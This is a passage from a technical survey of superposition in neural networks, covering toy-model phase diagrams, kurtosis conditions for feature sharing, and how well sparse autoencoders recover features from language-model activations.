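The first part rewards storing a feature. The second penalizes interference, but the ReLU removes the penalty when the overlap is negative, and a slightly negative bias can remove it for small positive overlaps. This is why antipodal pairs work so well when only one feature in the pair is active. They lose this advantage when both features are active, and such inputs contribute only to $L_2$ and later terms.

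In the network with five features, 81% of inputs have two or more active features at $p = 0.5$, but only 8% do at $p = 0.1$. At $p = 0.1$, the single-feature term has most of the weight.

In the running example, each feature is active on only one input in 20,000, but there are a million features, so an input almost never has exactly one active feature. The argument from $L_1$ therefore doesn't carry over directly. In the toy networks, features often fall into small groups, with the directions in each group perpendicular to those in the others, so features interfere only with others in their own group. A layer with 244 features per neuron can't use groups as small as pairs, and has to rely on interference from many features partly cancelling.

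### A phase diagram for two features

Two features in one dimension are enough to map the transition. Elhage and colleagues fixed the importance of one feature at 1, varied that of the other from 0.1 to 10, and varied $p$ from 1 down to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten networks and calculated the loss for three natural candidates, which were keeping only the first feature, keeping only the second, and storing both as an antipodal pair. The experiment and the calculation produced matching maps, with three regions and sharp borders.

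The border between dropping and sharing is easy to derive. Let the second feature have importance $I$, at most 1. Dropping it and always guessing its average costs $I$ times its variance, or $I(p/3 - p^2/4)$. An antipodal pair without biases makes errors only when both features are active. Each reading is then off by the smaller of the two values, whose average square is 1/6, so the pair costs $(1 + I)p^2/6$. Sharing is cheaper when

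$$p < \frac{4I}{2 + 5I}$$

If the two features are equally important, the second is worth storing at any density below 57%. If the second is a tenth as important, it is worth storing only below 16%. The threshold was 1/3 for the two on/off features in the earlier example, so the exact number depends on how feature values are distributed as well as on how often they are active.

The map for three features in two dimensions includes an extra possibility. The third feature can share a dimension with one of the others, or the other two can share one and leave the third its own.

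Shi and colleagues describe another possibility, which Tom McGrath found in a version of the two-feature network without biases. If both features are dense and important, they can end up with nearly the same direction. The activation is then about $0.71(x_1 + x_2)$, and the network outputs the average of the two values for both. For equally important features, this gives a loss of $p/3 - p^2/4$, which is lower than the $p/3$ from dropping one feature without a bias to fill in its average. With biases, blending and dropping give exactly the same loss, so training on dense, equally important features doesn't favor storing a single feature over a mixture.

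### Pairs, pentagons and tetrahedra

That indifference also appeared in a larger experiment by Elhage and colleagues, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. To measure how much room each feature gets, they gave it a score, which they called its dimensionality and which works out as

$$\frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

The sum includes the feature's inner product with itself, so a feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. A dropped feature scores 0. When features were dense, the network used about one dimension per stored direction on average, but the individual scores did not gather at 1. Its 30 dimensions held arbitrary mixtures of features. As features became sparser, the scores clustered at a few fractions:

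| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Antipodal pairs persisted over a wide range of densities. The shapes the features form resemble solutions to the Thomson problem of how electrons that repel one another would arrange themselves on a sphere. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this elegant geometry is at least partly a quirk of their setup.

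The way a network arranges features also depends on how often each one is active. With five features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, the best solution is a regular pentagon. Making one feature more common pushes the other directions away from it. When that feature is instead about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the solution changes suddenly, and the network drops it and stores the remaining four as two pairs. This happens even though rarity in general is what allows features to share dimensions.

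### Readable neurons and missing features

In the networks above, no activation function acts on the compressed layer, so its neurons have no special status. Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU there and trained networks with ten features, of decreasing importance, and five neurons. For each density they trained 1,000 networks and kept the best:

| Probability that a feature is active | Neurons with a single feature | Features stored |
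|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 5 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.04 or less | 0 | 10 |

In the first row, each neuron is easy to interpret because it stands for one feature, but half of the features are missing. In the last row, no neuron can be interpreted on its own, but each of the ten features has its own pair of neurons, since five neurons form exactly ten pairs.

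This network has a weakness as a model, because the ReLU does nothing useful for the task and training tends to work around it. A second experiment used a task for which the ReLU is useful. A network with 40 neurons had to output the absolute value of each of 100 features, which had values between $-1$ and 1. Computing one absolute value exactly takes two neurons, because $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$.

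When each feature was active on every input, or on 30% of inputs, each neuron represented a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly mixed. At 3%, a small number were highly mixed and represented the less important features, and at 0.1%, every neuron was highly mixed.

Forty neurons in separate pairs can handle only 20 of the 100 features. Leaving out the other 80 would barely increase the training loss, because each feature had only 0.8 times the importance of the one before, and the last 80 together made up about 1% of the total importance. A researcher could not tell from the tidy neurons or the low loss that 80 features were missing, and a feature that matters little to the training objective may be the one the researcher is looking for.

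At intermediate densities, some neurons represented two features unequally. One such neuron might have input weights of 2 for feature A and $-1/2$ for feature B, with output weights of 1/2 and 2. Feature B then barely affects the output for A, but A strongly affects the output for B. A second neuron suppresses the output for B when A would cause a false signal there. If both features are active, the network preserves the output for A at the expense of the output for B.

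A layer's neurons may therefore be readable because it represents few enough features to give each its own neuron, or because it has dropped the others. Elhage and colleagues note that the share of polysemantic neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 rises with depth, and they suggest that later layers detect rarer things. This fits the toy results, though other differences between layers could also explain the rise.

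### The fourth-moment condition

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* gives an exact condition for sharing in a network simple enough to solve. The target is a single number, $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The network takes $d$ weighted sums of the features, squares them, adds them up and adds a constant. The features are independent, with mean zero, variance 1 and kurtosis $\kappa$, which in this case is just the average of $x_i^4$. With the best constant, the expected squared error is

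$$(\kappa - 1) \sum_i \big(\|w_i\|^2 - v_i\big)^2 + 2 \sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2$$

The first sum measures the network's error on each feature's own effect. The second measures interactions between pairs of features that appear in the network's output but not in the target. Higher kurtosis increases the weight of the first kind of error relative to the second, so allowing some interference can lower the total loss.

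Two features of importance 1 in one dimension show where the threshold lies. Keeping one and dropping the other costs $\kappa - 1$. If both have the squared weight $s$, the cost is

$$2(\kappa - 1)(1 - s)^2 + 4s^2$$

This is lowest at $s = (\kappa - 1)/(\kappa + 1)$, where it equals $4(\kappa - 1)/(\kappa + 1)$. Sharing gives the lower value exactly when $\kappa$ exceeds 3.

The general solution has the same threshold. If $\kappa$ is 3 or less, the network gives the $d$ most important features a dimension each and ignores the rest. Above 3, features of intermediate importance share dimensions, and the most important feature in that group can be up to $(\kappa - 1)/2$ times as important as the least. This ratio falls to 1 at $\kappa = 3$. The threshold is the kurtosis of a normal variable because rotating independent normal features of equal variance produces features that are also independent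 and normal, with the same variance.

Sparsity raises kurtosis. If a feature is active with probability $p$ and then takes a uniform random value between $-a$ and $a$, its kurtosis is $9/(5p)$, which exceeds 3 when $p$ is below 60%. The kurtosis of an on/off feature, measured from its average, is $1/(p(1-p)) - 3$, which exceeds 3 when the feature is on less than about 21% or more than about 79% of the time. In the running example, an on/off feature has a kurtosis of about 20,000 with 50 active features and about 2,000 with 500. By this criterion, sharing would remain worthwhile even with 500 active features, when a simple readout of all million features already fails.

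Networks trained with ReLU or GELU instead of a squared activation showed the same broad pattern. Features jumped from ignored to dedicated at high density and made the transition gradually when they were sparse. Shi and colleagues caution that the threshold is specific to this loss and describes the best solution, which training may not find.

### Correlated features

So far the features have mostly been independent. If active features depend on one another strongly enough, many can be active without any of these losses. In the color layer, suppose that the three values always add up to 1. All three primaries can now be present, as in $(0.5,\ 0.3,\ 0.2)$, and a linear readout still recovers every one of them:

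$$w_{\text{red}} \cdot h = r - \tfrac{1}{2}(g + b) = \tfrac{3}{2}\left(r - \tfrac{1}{3}\right)$$

When red is above its usual level of 1/3, green and blue together must be below theirs by the same amount. Their interference then adds to red's own signal. The three values vary in only two independent ways, which matches the layer's two dimensions.

Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. They show that if the covariance matrix of the features has rank at most $d$, a linear readout with a bias can recover all the features exactly, no matter how many are active. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favors such solutions during training. Storing $n$ features along separate directions of length one requires squared weights that add up to $n$, whereas the low-rank solution needs only $d$.

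To test this on realistic data, they trained autoencoders to encode which of 10,000 common words occur in Wikipedia passages. The names of the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, because neighbouring months tend to occur in the same passages. A linear readout explained 98% of the variance of the month words, although no two of their directions were perpendicular.

In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout explained at least half of the variance for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear one to do so. The covariance of real text is only approximately low-rank, and the remaining variance still causes interference that a ReLU has to filter out.

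A readout that detects a feature partly from the features that usually accompany it can fail when they are absent. For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, the readout explained more than half of the variance on ordinary passages, but it recovered almost nothing when given one of these words alone. The reading reflects the context as much as the word, so it will mislead on an unusual passage. This kind of readout is likely to do badly on inputs that researchers design to break normal patterns.

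Elhage and colleagues had already seen correlated features behave differently from independent ones. They trained a network with ten dimensions on two sets of ten features, where the features in each set were always active together. The directions within each set were almost perpendicular, so the ten active features barely interfered with one another. Features that never occur together tended to get opposite directions.

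A plane didn't have room for perpendicular directions for three correlated pairs of features. Below a density of about 5%, the network kept all six features. At higher densities the pairs merged one after another, and by about 25% the network represented only the sum of each pair. From around 50%, the solution was close to ordinary principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. A merged pair reconstructs typical inputs well, but nobody can tell from it which of the two features was stronger.

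### A few dense features

The number of active features can also be high because a few features are active nearly all the time. Suppose 450 features in the running example are active on every input, along with a varying set of 50 from the remaining million or so. The total is again 500, but the layer can reserve 450 perpendicular dimensions for the dense features and use the other 3,646 for the rest.

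The sparse features then receive interference only from one another, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50/3646} \approx 0.12$. About ten absent features exceed a threshold of 1/2, instead of 76,000. The dense features receive no interference, so a linear readout recovers their values exactly.

In the model in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, sufficiently important features get their own dimension while less important ones share. The stretched pentagon, in which a more common feature pushed the others away, is a mild version of this. Sparse autoencoders trained on language models also find some latents active on a large share of inputs, which could be features with their own dimension. This works only while such features are few, because each uses up a whole dimension.

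## Recovering features from trained language models

Basis pursuit and the ReLU readouts both start from known feature directions. Researchers studying a trained language model have only a layer's recorded activations, so they must work out the directions in $W$ and the feature values in $x$ together.

### Learning directions from activations

Some ambiguity is unavoidable and harmless. Reordering the features changes nothing, and neither does doubling a direction while halving its feature's values. Choosing the wrong directions does matter. In the layer with three neurons, using the three neuron axes as the feature directions would reproduce every activation exactly, since any three numbers are a sum of multiples of the axes. But only the direction for "date", which lies along the third axis, would be correct. A French text would seem to contain two features, with values 0.6 and 0.8.

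Perfect reconstruction therefore proves nothing on its own. The clue against the axes is that they need two active entries where the true list needs one. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that this clue can be enough. They assume that:

1. the activations equal $Wx$ exactly, and at most $k$ features are active on each input;
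2. no two different inputs with at most $k$ active features produce the same activations;
3. the researcher knows $n$ and $k$;
4. the data contain enough varied inputs for every possible set of $k$ features.

Any list of $n$ directions that reproduces all the data exactly, with at most $k$ active entries per input, is then the true list up to order and scale.

The proof is short for $k = 1$. Each input is a multiple of one true direction and must also be a multiple of one direction in the rival list, so every true direction is parallel to some rival direction. Two true directions can't be parallel to the same rival direction, because they would then be parallel to each other, which the second assumption rules out. Both lists have $n$ entries, so they match one to one.

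The argument for larger $k$ also uses the pigeonhole principle. Inputs with the same $k$ active features fill a $k$-dimensional subspace. The rival list must explain each input with one of its $\binom{n}{k}$ sets of $k$ entries. Given $k\binom{n}{k}$ such inputs, at least $k$ of them must use the same rival set, so that set spans the same subspace as the original features. The subspaces then determine the directions. For $k = 2$, the plane of features 1 and 2 meets the plane of features 1 and 3 only along $w_1$.

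If the feature values are random, $(k+1)\binom{n}{k}$ inputs are enough. That is 135 inputs for ten features with two active at a time, and about $10^{237}$ for the running example. The theorem gives only a sufficient number, so far fewer may be enough in practice, but no collection of text could satisfy its fourth assumption at this size. The theorem also doesn't provide a method for finding the list.

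Hillar and Sommer illustrate the result with small patches of natural images, which a random matrix compresses to half their size. A dictionary (a list of directions) learned from the compressed patches looks like noise, but comparing each entry's values with the original patches reveals the same edge-like patterns found in a dictionary learned from the uncompressed patches. Similarly, a reader can't interpret a direction made of 4,096 numbers in a language model without looking at the texts on which it is active.

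### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool for learning such a dictionary is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. It handles one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time:

1. The encoder takes $m$ weighted sums of the token's activations $h$ and adds a bias to each, which gives $W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}$.
2. A sparsity rule $f$ sets most of these numbers to zero. The result is $z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}})$, and its $m$ entries are the values of the latents.
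3. The decoder adds up one learned direction per active latent, each multiplied by the latent's value, to give the reconstruction $\hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$.
4. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the loss, which in the original version is $\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$.

If training succeeds, the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ estimate the feature directions and $z$ estimates the feature values. The sparsity rule differs between versions:

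| Version | Latents that stay active | What controls their number |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | Those with positive sums | The size of $\lambda$ |
| TopK | The $K$ largest on each token | $K$ |
| BatchTopK | The largest across a batch of tokens | The average per token |
| JumpReLU | Those above a learned threshold | A penalty on the number active |

The French question from earlier has activations $(0.6,\ 2.0,\ 1.6)$. If an autoencoder has already learned the four true directions and also uses them in its encoder, the sums are 1.96 for "French", 1.44 for "dog", 2.48 for "question" and 1.6 for "date". A plain ReLU without a bias would leave all four latents active. TopK with $K = 2$ correctly keeps "question" and "French", but their values are too high because the two directions overlap. Training can correct this by giving the encoder different weights from the decoder.

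The penalty in the original version makes the autoencoder underestimate every active feature. For a single latent with a direction of length one and a true value of $x$, the loss is $(x - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = x - \lambda/2$. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured the effect in a toy model by keeping the same latents active and refitting their values. Refitting raised the values by 22.5% on average but hardly changed those of a TopK autoencoder.

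A problem with TopK is that latents that are never among the k most active stop learning, or "die". Shi and colleagues report that up to 90% of the latents in very large TopK dictionaries died until OpenAI researchers added a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the others miss.

All these encoders are single-layer readouts. Vompa argues that they could therefore miss features that a language model reads over several layers, and proposes an encoder that repeatedly corrects its own estimate. Other researchers argue that if reading a feature takes an iterative solver, the model may be unable to use that feature either. Shi and colleagues point out that those researchers did not test this argument.

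### When training finds the true features

Theorists have recently asked when training such an autoencoder would recover the true directions, assuming the activations really were sparse sums. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most encouraging answer. Its result requires that few features are active at once, that active features aren't too weak, and that the directions are nearly perpendicular. Also, among the inputs that activate one feature, the fraction that also activate any particular other feature must be well below $1/\sqrt n$.

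Under these conditions, the true directions are essentially the smallest list that explains the data. A longer list can differ only by splitting features into several entries. Chen and colleagues also prove that a simplified training method finds every feature. In simulations with 256 features, the recovery rate fell sharply as co-occurrence approached $1/\sqrt{256}$, or about 6%.

In the running example, the limit on co-occurrence is 0.1%. Independent features fall well below it, because any other feature is active on only 0.005% of inputs. Features of real text often exceed the limit. For example, any text that mentions a border collie also mentions a dog, so those two features have a co-occurrence of 100%.

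The training theorem also requires very wide autoencoders, because its simplified latents learn independently and at least one must start close enough to each feature. If all active features are equally strong, the autoencoder needs roughly $n^{1+k/2}$ latents or more. That is about a million for 256 features with three active at once, although 2,048 were enough in the simulations. For the running example, it is $10^{156}$. Chen and colleagues note that real training does better because latents avoid features that others have already learned, an effect left out of their proof.

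Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. They study autoencoders that use the same weights for encoding and decoding and have no biases. In one of their examples, three features with values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 share two neurons. The first has a neuron to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second neuron. An optimal autoencoder has the right feature directions but returns the values 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature looks weaker than the first, and the third disappears. The reconstruction is still perfect, because the second neuron's activation is 0.2 either way.

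Cui and colleagues prove that recovery is complete when features are so rare that two are almost never active together. Having fifty features active at once is far from meeting this condition. The theorem also requires that no two feature directions have a positive inner product. A space of $d$ dimensions holds at most $2d$ such directions, so with 4,096 neurons the theorem covers at most 8,192 features.

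*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that the directions themselves can be wrong. Some autoencoders reach zero reconstruction loss without recovering a single true feature, much as the neuron axes did in the layer with three neurons. Training can also stall at a worse solution. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions, and one latent responds to both while a second latent is dead. The shared latent reconstructs either feature as the point halfway between them, and changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone doesn't reduce the loss.

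The analysis approximates the loss by treating each feature as if it were active alone. Its error bound is $(pn)^2$ times the largest possible loss, so the bound is informative only when fewer than one feature is active on average. In the running example, $(pn)^2$ is 2,500. As Shi and colleagues say, both negative results identify failures within particular models and don't show that every trained dictionary must fail in the same way.

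### Tests with known features

Experiments on artificial activations can go beyond what the theorems cover. Tang and colleagues trained several kinds of autoencoder on one such dataset, and Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used two others:

| | Tang and colleagues | Korznikov and colleagues, equal frequencies | Korznikov and colleagues, unequal frequencies |
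|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 1,000 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Neurons | 768 | 100 | 100 |
| Active at once, on average | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Recovered by TopK | 85% | 99.9% | 43% |
| Recovered by BatchTopK | 85% | almost none | 7–9% |
| Recovered by JumpReLU | 0% | almost none | 7–9% |

BatchTopK did well in the first test and badly in the others, which had 32 features per neuron instead of 1.3. In the second test, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent, although BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. When some features were much more common than others, every method found mainly the common ones, while explaining 71% of the variance.

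These results are good evidence against judging a dictionary by its reconstruction. They are weaker evidence about real language models, because 20 active features in 100 dimensions is a very dense case. By Donoho and Tanner's threshold, even basis pursuit with known directions and nonnegative values could recover only about 16. TopK still found nearly all the directions in the second test. Learning the directions can draw on millions of inputs, so it doesn't require recovering the exact values on any one input. The 0% for JumpReLU in the first test may also somewhat understate its performance, because Tang and colleagues compare the true directions with the encoder's weights, which needn't match them even in an autoencoder that works perfectly.

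### Dictionary sizes and the number of features

Sparse autoencoders for real models are large. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders from 2024 had 16 million latents for GPT-4 and 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet. Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 latents for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and 131,072 for Llama 3 8B, whose layers have 4,096 neurons, as in the running example. These numbers are not estimates of $n$.

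But the researchers chose these numbers. The last two are both exactly 32 times the number of neurons because the researchers set the multiplier to 32. Counting only the latents that ever become active lowers the figure for Claude 3 Sonnet to about 12 million, but that count also depends on the chosen dictionary size. In a comparison that Shi and colleagues describe, larger dictionaries had more active latents. Those dictionaries belonged to transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders and predict a block's output from its input.

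Larger dictionaries split features, so a latent for dogs in a small dictionary may become several latents for breeds in a larger one. The loss provides no criterion for when to stop splitting. Latents can also cluster around a direction that matters little to the model. In one case that Shi and colleagues review, an ordinary autoencoder placed 593 latents near a single direction along which the activations varied a lot, while an autoencoder trained to preserve the model's output and later activations placed two there. Perturbing that direction after the first token barely changed the output.

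Chen and colleagues cite evidence that TopK autoencoders trained on the same data learn noticeably different latents when they start from different random weights. Their method, which adjusts each latent's bias to control how often it is active, gave more consistent latents on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Consistency is useful, but it doesn't show that the latents are correct, because a method could make the same mistake every time.

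Gemma Scope is a collection of more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. According to its release notes, 30 million latents wouldn't establish that there are 30 million features, since many latents probably overlap.

A rival approach splits a model's weights, instead of its activations, into simple components, only a few of which should matter on any one input. This gives a more stable count. For a small four-layer language model, Shi and colleagues report that about 6,500 to 7,000 components stayed in use even when the number available varied eightfold. These components are pieces of computation, so their number can't simply replace $n$, but the result shows that a count need not depend on how many components the researcher makes available.

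### Active latents per token

The researcher also chooses the number of active latents. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on the same activations with 80, 115, 160, 225 and 320 active latents per token. When training uses a penalty instead of a fixed number, the researcher chooses $\lambda$, which has much the same effect.

A lower reconstruction error doesn't reveal the right choice. Bal trained autoencoders with 128 latents on a toy network that stored 22 features in eight dimensions. Each feature was active 5% of the time, so about one stored feature was active on a typical input. The table shows what TopK recovered, counting a feature if some latent's direction had a cosine of at least 0.9 with it, whatever the sign:

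| Latents allowed per input | Reconstruction loss | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |

The autoencoder with the best reconstruction recovered the fewest features. Eight independent directions are enough to reconstruct anything in eight dimensions, so an autoencoder that may use 13 can reconstruct well without finding the true ones. In a language model, the true features are unknown, so nobody can count how many an autoencoder has recovered, as the last column does here.

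Even if these settings can't measure $k$, we can check whether they would allow recovery. Suppose the layer in Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 neurons, had 73,728 features with random directions, of which 160 were active at once. Basis pursuit would succeed, because it could handle about 380 active features with nonnegative values. The tied readout with a threshold of $1/2$ would fail, producing about 2,100 false positives if active features had the value 1. Real feature values are less uniform and trained encoders are better than a tied readout, but this still suggests that the choice of decoder matters at these settings.

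### What the dictionaries leave out

The BatchTopK autoencoder that Korznikov and colleagues trained with 160 active latents explained about 85% of the variance. The remaining 15% could be noise, rare features that the dictionary lacks, or structure that doesn't fit a sparse sum. Models can depend on what an autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Shi and colleagues describe work on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, in which about 100 latents accounted for most of its behavior on subject-verb agreement. That analysis kept the reconstruction error as an unexplained part of the circuit, and removing the error from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

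Some latents are active on a large share of tokens, even though the dictionary is meant to be sparse. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue that many of these dense latents represent real features. When the researchers removed the directions covered by dense latents and trained new autoencoders on what was left, few new dense latents appeared. This suggests that the density comes from the model's activations rather than from a quirk of autoencoder training. Some dense latents track position in the text. Dense latents also tend to form pairs with opposite directions, which makes sense because a latent's value can't be negative, so a feature that takes both signs needs two latents. Dense latents raise the average number of active latents, which makes that average a poor measure of how sparse the other features are.

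Absorption is a more troublesome failure. Suppose "dog" and "border collie" are two features with perpendicular directions, and both have value 1 when a text mentions a border collie. The faithful description uses two active latents, whose values add up to 2. But a single latent pointing halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same activations with a value of $\sqrt 2$, or 1.41. This is sparser under any of the sparsity rules, so training favors a collie latent that absorbs the dog feature. The dog latent is then inactive on border collies, and someone using it to find every mention of a dog would miss them.

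Tang and colleagues prove that hierarchies like this one make such patterns possible. Shi and colleagues describe a remedy called the Matryoshka autoencoder, in which the first part of the dictionary must reconstruct the activations alone, then a larger part, and so on. The general latents must therefore work without help from the specialised ones. On a test that uses the first letters of words, this reduced the absorption score from 0.49 to 0.05 but lowered explained variance by two percentage points.

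A latent can also have the right direction and never respond to its feature. Bal looked for this among the 22 stored features of the toy network. In a badly trained autoencoder, 17 of the matched latents were never active when their feature was, and even a good one had two such latents. Antipodal pairs, which are features that point in opposite directions, explain part of this. One latent matches both directions up to sign, but its value can't be negative, so it responds to only one of the features. Changing that latent by hand can still steer the other feature. In GPT-2, only 7 of 83 chosen concepts had a matching latent, and one of those seven failed the test. This was a small check by a single researcher, so the failure rate means little, but the test is worth running on any latent meant for monitoring.

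Some features may not have a single direction. For example, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*). An autoencoder could represent this circle with seven latents, one for each day, or with four latents along the two axes of its plane. Both sets reconstruct the circle well, but neither shows that the days form one. This makes features awkward to count, since the same structure could be one feature, two, four or seven.

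### Autoencoders with nearly random directions

If the usual tests of a dictionary reward true features, an autoencoder that can't learn them should fail. Korznikov and colleagues trained three such autoencoders. In one, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the encoder's weights did. In the third, the decoder's directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The main comparison gave these scores:

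| Test | Trained normally | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a written description predicts a latent's activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well a few latents detect a labelled concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How precisely changing latents edits the model's behavior | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The result resembles that of a control experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues, in which annotators found patterns in random directions as often as in the model's own coordinates. A good description or a successful edit is not enough to establish that a latent's direction is a feature of the model.

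Still, these autoencoders learn more than the word "random" suggests. Each of the first two learns half of its weights freely. With a random decoder, for example, training still decides which texts activate each latent, and the descriptions and the concept tests depend on those activations. The third has more freedom than the figure of 0.8 implies. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point. This is far more than the 0.02 or so that is typical of two random directions in 2,304 dimensions. With 73,728 random starting points, some latent could reach a cosine of about 0.67 with any given feature.

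Korznikov and colleagues introduced the third version because they noticed that the loss of ordinary autoencoders levels off while the directions are still near their starting values. Normal training may therefore stop well short of the true directions too. The comparison doesn't show whether the trained dictionaries are bad or the tests are too easy, and Korznikov and colleagues claim only that the tests are insufficient.

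### Interventions

People who defend sparse autoencoders often point to interventions. In the best-known example, from Anthropic's 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers took a latent that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and raised it far above its normal range. The model began to describe itself as the bridge. This change matched the latent's label, which a correlation with bridge texts alone would not have guaranteed. Engels and colleagues also found that moving a point around their circular features changed the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

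These results are hard to explain if the directions are unrelated to what the model computes, but they could occur even if a latent's direction only partly overlaps with the true one. Adding a large multiple of a direction that has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the "Golden Gate Bridge" direction would also add a lot of the bridge feature. Interventions therefore need a comparison, especially since the constrained autoencoders did as well as the normal ones on the editing test. A convincing comparison would show that the learned direction works better than nearby directions, at realistic strengths and with fewer side effects.

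Interventions also test one latent at a time, and researchers have examined only a small part of the dictionary, selected for latents that make good examples. Even if all of these latents were true features, the total number of features would remain unknown.

### Loss and layer width

Another line of evidence does not use dictionaries. A language model's prediction error, or loss, falls roughly as a power of the model's size. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Liu, Liu and Gore propose that interference between overlapping features partly explains this decline. In a layer of width $d$, the squared overlap of two evenly spread directions averages $1/d$. If interference dominates the loss, the loss should fall in proportion to $1/d$, so doubling the layer's width should halve it.

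In Shi and colleagues' toy models, the part of the loss that depends on width was inversely proportional to width when the models stored many more features than dimensions. They report that open-weight language models came close to this, with a fitted exponent of $0.91 \pm 0.04$ compared with the predicted 1. At 0.91, doubling the width reduces that part of the loss to 53% of its former value.

To compare with real models, the study treats tokens as the features and examines the language-model head, the final weights that turn activations into a score for each possible next token. The advantage is that $n$, the number of features, is known. Llama 3 8B has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary but only 4,096 dimensions to separate them, so the directions in its head must overlap. But the token count is set by the model's design, so it doesn't show how many features the earlier layers represent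 or whether tokens are the right units there.

The exponent is also weaker evidence than it looks, because wider models usually have more layers and more training data, and an exponent near 1 could arise in other ways. The predicted exponent also depends on how steeply feature frequencies fall from the most common to the rarest. If they fall steeply enough, the toy model's exponent changes to $2(\alpha - 1)$, where $\alpha$ measures the steepness. Token frequencies have an $\alpha$ of about 1, so the $1/d$ rule should hold for them. Shi and colleagues suggest a more direct test in which researchers change the width or the feature frequencies and check whether the loss changes as expected from interference.
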